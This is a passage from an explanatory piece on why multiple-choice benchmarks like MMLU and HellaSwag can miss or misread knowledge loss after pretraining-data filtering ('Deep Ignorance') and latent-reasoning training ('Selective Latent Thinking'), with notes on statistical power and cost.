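These benchmarks can also miss losses in knowledge close to what a filter removes. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* includes terms such as "inactivated vaccine", "immunodeficient mice" and "bioinformatics", which are common in ordinary medical research. HellaSwag and PIQA have little to do with these topics. MMLU's high school and college biology questions are more relevant, but there are only 454 of them, so two models trained from scratch would have to differ by about 4.6 points for the gap to be significant. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their filters might change a model "in unpredictable ways beyond the scope of standard benchmarks".

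### Why researchers still use them

These tests cost very little to run compared with training a model. O'Brien and colleagues spent $476,000 on pretraining, and repeating every run would have roughly doubled that. They defend multiple-choice questions as a standardised way to measure what a base model knows, since it has not yet learned to respond like an assistant. They ran most tests with the default settings of a widely used evaluation program, which makes their scores easier to compare with other teams'.

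The tests are also good at detecting severe damage. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) used MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag to check models that had learned to do part of their reasoning in internal numbers instead of words. CoLaR, an earlier method of this kind, had reduced a small Llama model's MMLU score from 46.1% to 25.4%, which is about chance level and too large a drop to need a statistical test. *Selective Latent Thinking* concludes that the model had lost its general knowledge, but the model still scored 50.8% on HellaSwag, twice the chance level, so it may have lost the ability to answer with letters more than the knowledge itself.
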